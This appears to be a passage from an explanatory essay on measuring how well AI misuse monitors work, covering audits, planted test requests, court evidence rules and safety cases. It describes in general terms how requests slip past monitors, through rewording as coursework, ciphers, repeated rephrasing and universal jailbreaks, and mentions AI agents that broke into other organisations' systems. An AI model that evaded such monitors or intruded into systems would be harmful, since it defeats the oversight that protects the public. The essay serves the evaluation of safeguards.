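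The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. A defendant can question a police dog's handler in court and ask the judge to order the police to produce their records. Users and customers of an AI company usually see only what it publishes, and the company chooses which month and version to report on and what unit to count in.

Most of the checks for a certification test apply to a misuse monitor with little change, but the field record is harder to use because misuse is so rare.

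### A worked assessment

All the numbers in this example are invented. A service handles 100 million conversations in September, and 100 of them, or one in a million, are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The monitor flags 20,000 conversations, and reviewers correctly confirm 60 as misuse. The monitor misses the other 40 attempts, so its recall is 60%, but the developer doesn't know about those 40.

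Precision is only 0.3%, even though the false positive rate is 0.02%. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by about 3,000, but misuse is so rare that nearly every flag is still wrong. A low false positive rate, the note's fourth condition, therefore doesn't guarantee probable cause.

**Random audit.** The developer's staff read 10,000 passed conversations, chosen at random, and find no misuse. By the zero-miss bound, up to about 0.03% of passed conversations could still be misuse. That would be up to about 30,000 misses, in a month that had 100 cases in total. From this audit, the developer can conclude only that recall is above about 0.2%.

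The audit would probably not have revealed a much worse monitor either. If the monitor had missed 940 cases, giving it a recall of 6%, a sample of 10,000 conversations would still have contained no misses about 91% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 actual misses, staff would have to read about 7.2 million conversations. At two minutes each, that would take 120 people a full year.

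**Audit by score.** Staff next read 20,000 of the 100,000 highest-scoring passed conversations and find 5 cases of misuse. This implies about 25 misses in that band, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 54. Even 10 misses would limit recall to about 86%, so the developer now knows that the monitor isn't nearly perfect. But there could still be thousands of misses among the other 99.9 million conversations, so the lower limit on recall is still close to zero.

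**Planted cases.** Testers then send 100 prohibited requests of each of three kinds through ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers. They later remove these requests from the field record.

| Planted request | Flagged | 95% confidence interval | Real cases in the month, if all were of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | 63 |
| Reworded as coursework | 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | 86 |
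| Written in a cipher | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | 300 |

The last column divides the 60 confirmed cases by the recall for each kind. If real misuse is a mixture of these three kinds, there were between about 63 and 300 cases, a much more useful estimate than an upper limit of 30,000. But the monitor might miss every case of a kind the testers left out, and the intervals assume that the 100 requests of each kind were independent.

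**Outside reports.** Other companies, victims and the police report 20 cases of misuse from the same month, and the monitor had flagged 9 of them. That gives an estimated recall of 45%, with an interval of 23% to 68%. The estimate may be too low because outsiders have less reason to report accounts that the developer has already closed.

The developer can also look up the scores of the 11 reported cases that the monitor missed. Suppose 6 were in the high-scoring band and 5 were below it. Those 5 show that the lower band contains real misuse, which the random audit had almost no chance of finding. If all misses split the same way, 25 in the upper band implies about 46 in total and recall of about 57%. This estimate is rough. Even if the 25 is exact, a split based on only 11 cases is consistent with recall anywhere from about 36% to 67%.

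The developer could then publish this claim:

*In September, reviewers confirmed misuse in 60 of the 20,000 conversations that version 4 of our monitor flagged, out of 100 million; it caught 95%, 70% and 20% of three kinds of planted request and 9 of 20 cases that outsiders reported, so it probably misses a large share of real misuse, but our audits were too small to put a useful upper limit on the number.*

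The same evidence would support a headline of "95% detection" if the developer mentioned only the plain requests.

### What a flag can justify

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it does with a flag, or with the absence of one.

| Action | Main harm from an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a reply | A legitimate user gets no answer | False alarm rate on real traffic |
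| Banning an account | An innocent user loses access | Precision after human review, and a working appeal |
| Telling the police | An innocent person comes under investigation | Very high precision, from reviewers who judge the conversation separately |
| Giving evidence in court | A wrongful conviction | Error rates on similar cases, with upper bounds, and a chance for the defence to test the monitor |
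| Claiming that a model is safe to release | Misuse harms other people | Miss rates for each kind of attack, and the time attackers need to get through |

In the example, blocking every flagged conversation would affect one harmless conversation in 5,000. That seems tolerable if the user can rephrase the question, but less tolerable if the blocks fall mostly on one group, such as biologists.

Banning every flagged user would be indefensible, because there would be about 332 mistaken bans for each correct one (assuming one conversation per user). Human review helps, but it has to be very accurate. The example assumes the reviewers made no mistakes. If they had wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would have added 199 innocent users to the 60 guilty ones, and about three in four bans would have been mistaken.

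A second reviewer with the same error rate, working independently, would reduce the 199 to about 2 and raise precision to about 97%. In practice, a conversation that misled one reviewer is more likely to mislead another, so the developer should measure precision after both reviews instead of calculating it.

A report to the police needs at least this much care. After a single review with a 1% error rate, precision would be 23%, well below the roughly 45% that federal judges, on average, gave for probable cause. The Harvard note suggests that a program give an agent an anonymised summary, which the agent could use to seek a warrant before seeing more. AI companies could do something similar when nobody is in immediate danger.

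### Monitor output in court and proposed Rule 707

A prosecutor who has the conversation can show it to the jury. The monitor's error rates matter when the prosecutor also wants to use its conclusion, for example that the conversation contained real help toward a weapon.

If an expert presents that verdict, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires reliable methods. The rules are less clear when the witness isn't an expert. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. His argument appears in the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

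Proposed Rule 707 was meant to fill this gap. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that it had received mixed responses to the draft it released for public comment in August 2025. Some commenters wanted to wait until there was a problem to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

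The Committee met on 7 May 2026 and did not send the rule forward. It rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to apply the main requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof. The accompanying note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

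The note also suggests questions for the judge, several of which suit misuse monitors well:

- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case?
- What records does it keep or delete, and can anyone reproduce or audit its output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and do they and the opposing side have access to it?

Like *Daubert*, the draft doesn't specify which error rate should be low. If the prosecution relies on a flag, false alarms matter most. But a defendant might argue that the monitor checked his conversations and never flagged them, and the jury would then need to know how often it misses misuse. In the worked example, a pass cuts the odds of misuse only to about 40% of what they were.

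Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The Committee agreed that the revised draft needed another round of public comment, but first wanted to hear from technical and legal experts. At a meeting on 15 October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

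### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

To claim that a model is safe to release, a developer has to show that the misuse its safeguards miss won't cause too much harm. It can organise the evidence as a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, roughly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that its model can't cause the harm, or that safeguards will prevent people from using it to do so.

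Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the argument from safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each red-teamer needs to get past the safeguards, rather than trying to measure recall on real traffic. To save time, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them, and adds the estimated time needed to get a new account to the recorded time.

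The developer then estimates how many people would put in that much time. In simplified notation:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards slow people down:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

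A person makes r requests at Q per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. If 100 requests at 5 a day would take 20 days, and evasion takes another 60, the person has the same chance of success after 80 days that they would otherwise have had after 20. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the model from the harm expected with it, and compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

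The result depends heavily on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose the safeguards raise the time an attempt takes from 20 days to 80, and an attempt succeeds only if the person keeps going to the end. If half of those who start would spend 20 days but only a tenth would spend 80, the safeguards prevent 80% of the successes. If four in ten would spend 80 days, the safeguards prevent only 20%. Clymer and colleagues would get these figures by surveying experts, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

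Measuring time instead of recall makes sense because the same recall can offer very different protection. Suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others. Someone who needs one answer and can try ten wordings has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one past it. Someone who needs ten answers without a single flag has about a one in 10,000 chance. The monitor is therefore far more useful when harm takes many requests and the developer bans users quickly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm.

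The method also covers only "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so it would not apply to a state-backed group such as GTG-1002. The example relies on expert judgment alone for several steps, including whether the test requests resemble real ones.

Because attackers adapt, the developer keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them. If the estimated risk is projected to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. The researchers conclude that a month is short enough, though they call the figure arbitrary.

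That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak, which may not be enough. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A jailbreak that a small group kept to itself could go unnoticed for longer. The developer should therefore check its safety case against real cases that the monitor missed. If outside reports show that novices evaded the monitor in a week when red-teamers needed two months, the estimate of evasion time is wrong.

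### Who could certify a monitor

A developer writes its own safety case, so someone else needs to check it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, partly provides for this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess whether their safeguards work as planned and how people might get around them, and normally to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose the most serious risks. The code does not set a maximum miss rate or require an estimate of recall on real traffic, so a company could presumably comply using red-team results alone.

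Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 law on AI auditors also concern outside checks. An audit can confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan even if no one has counted the cases the monitor missed. Anyone relying on such an audit should check how many positives it tested, where they came from and what share the monitor caught.

The best argument for outside audits is that developers overlook problems in their own systems. An auditor who asked for a list of every route to the model could have found the contractor platforms that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't cover. An auditor also has less reason than the developer to choose an easy test or report only the best month.

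There are reasonable objections to independent audits. Auditors would need access to private conversations and to details of the monitor that could help attackers. Their findings could be out of date within weeks. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, just as some police-dog associations have easier tests than others. Independence also doesn't fix a bad method, as the outside audit of ShotSpotter shows.

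Outside audits still seem worthwhile if the auditor controls the sampling and the planted cases. To avoid exposing many more conversations, the auditor could pick conversations at random, mix in known cases of misuse, and have the developer's own reviewers read them all to see how many of the known cases they catch. The auditor would then need to read only a small share of the real conversations. Any certificate should name the version of the monitor and the routes to the model that it covers, and should lapse when either changes substantially.
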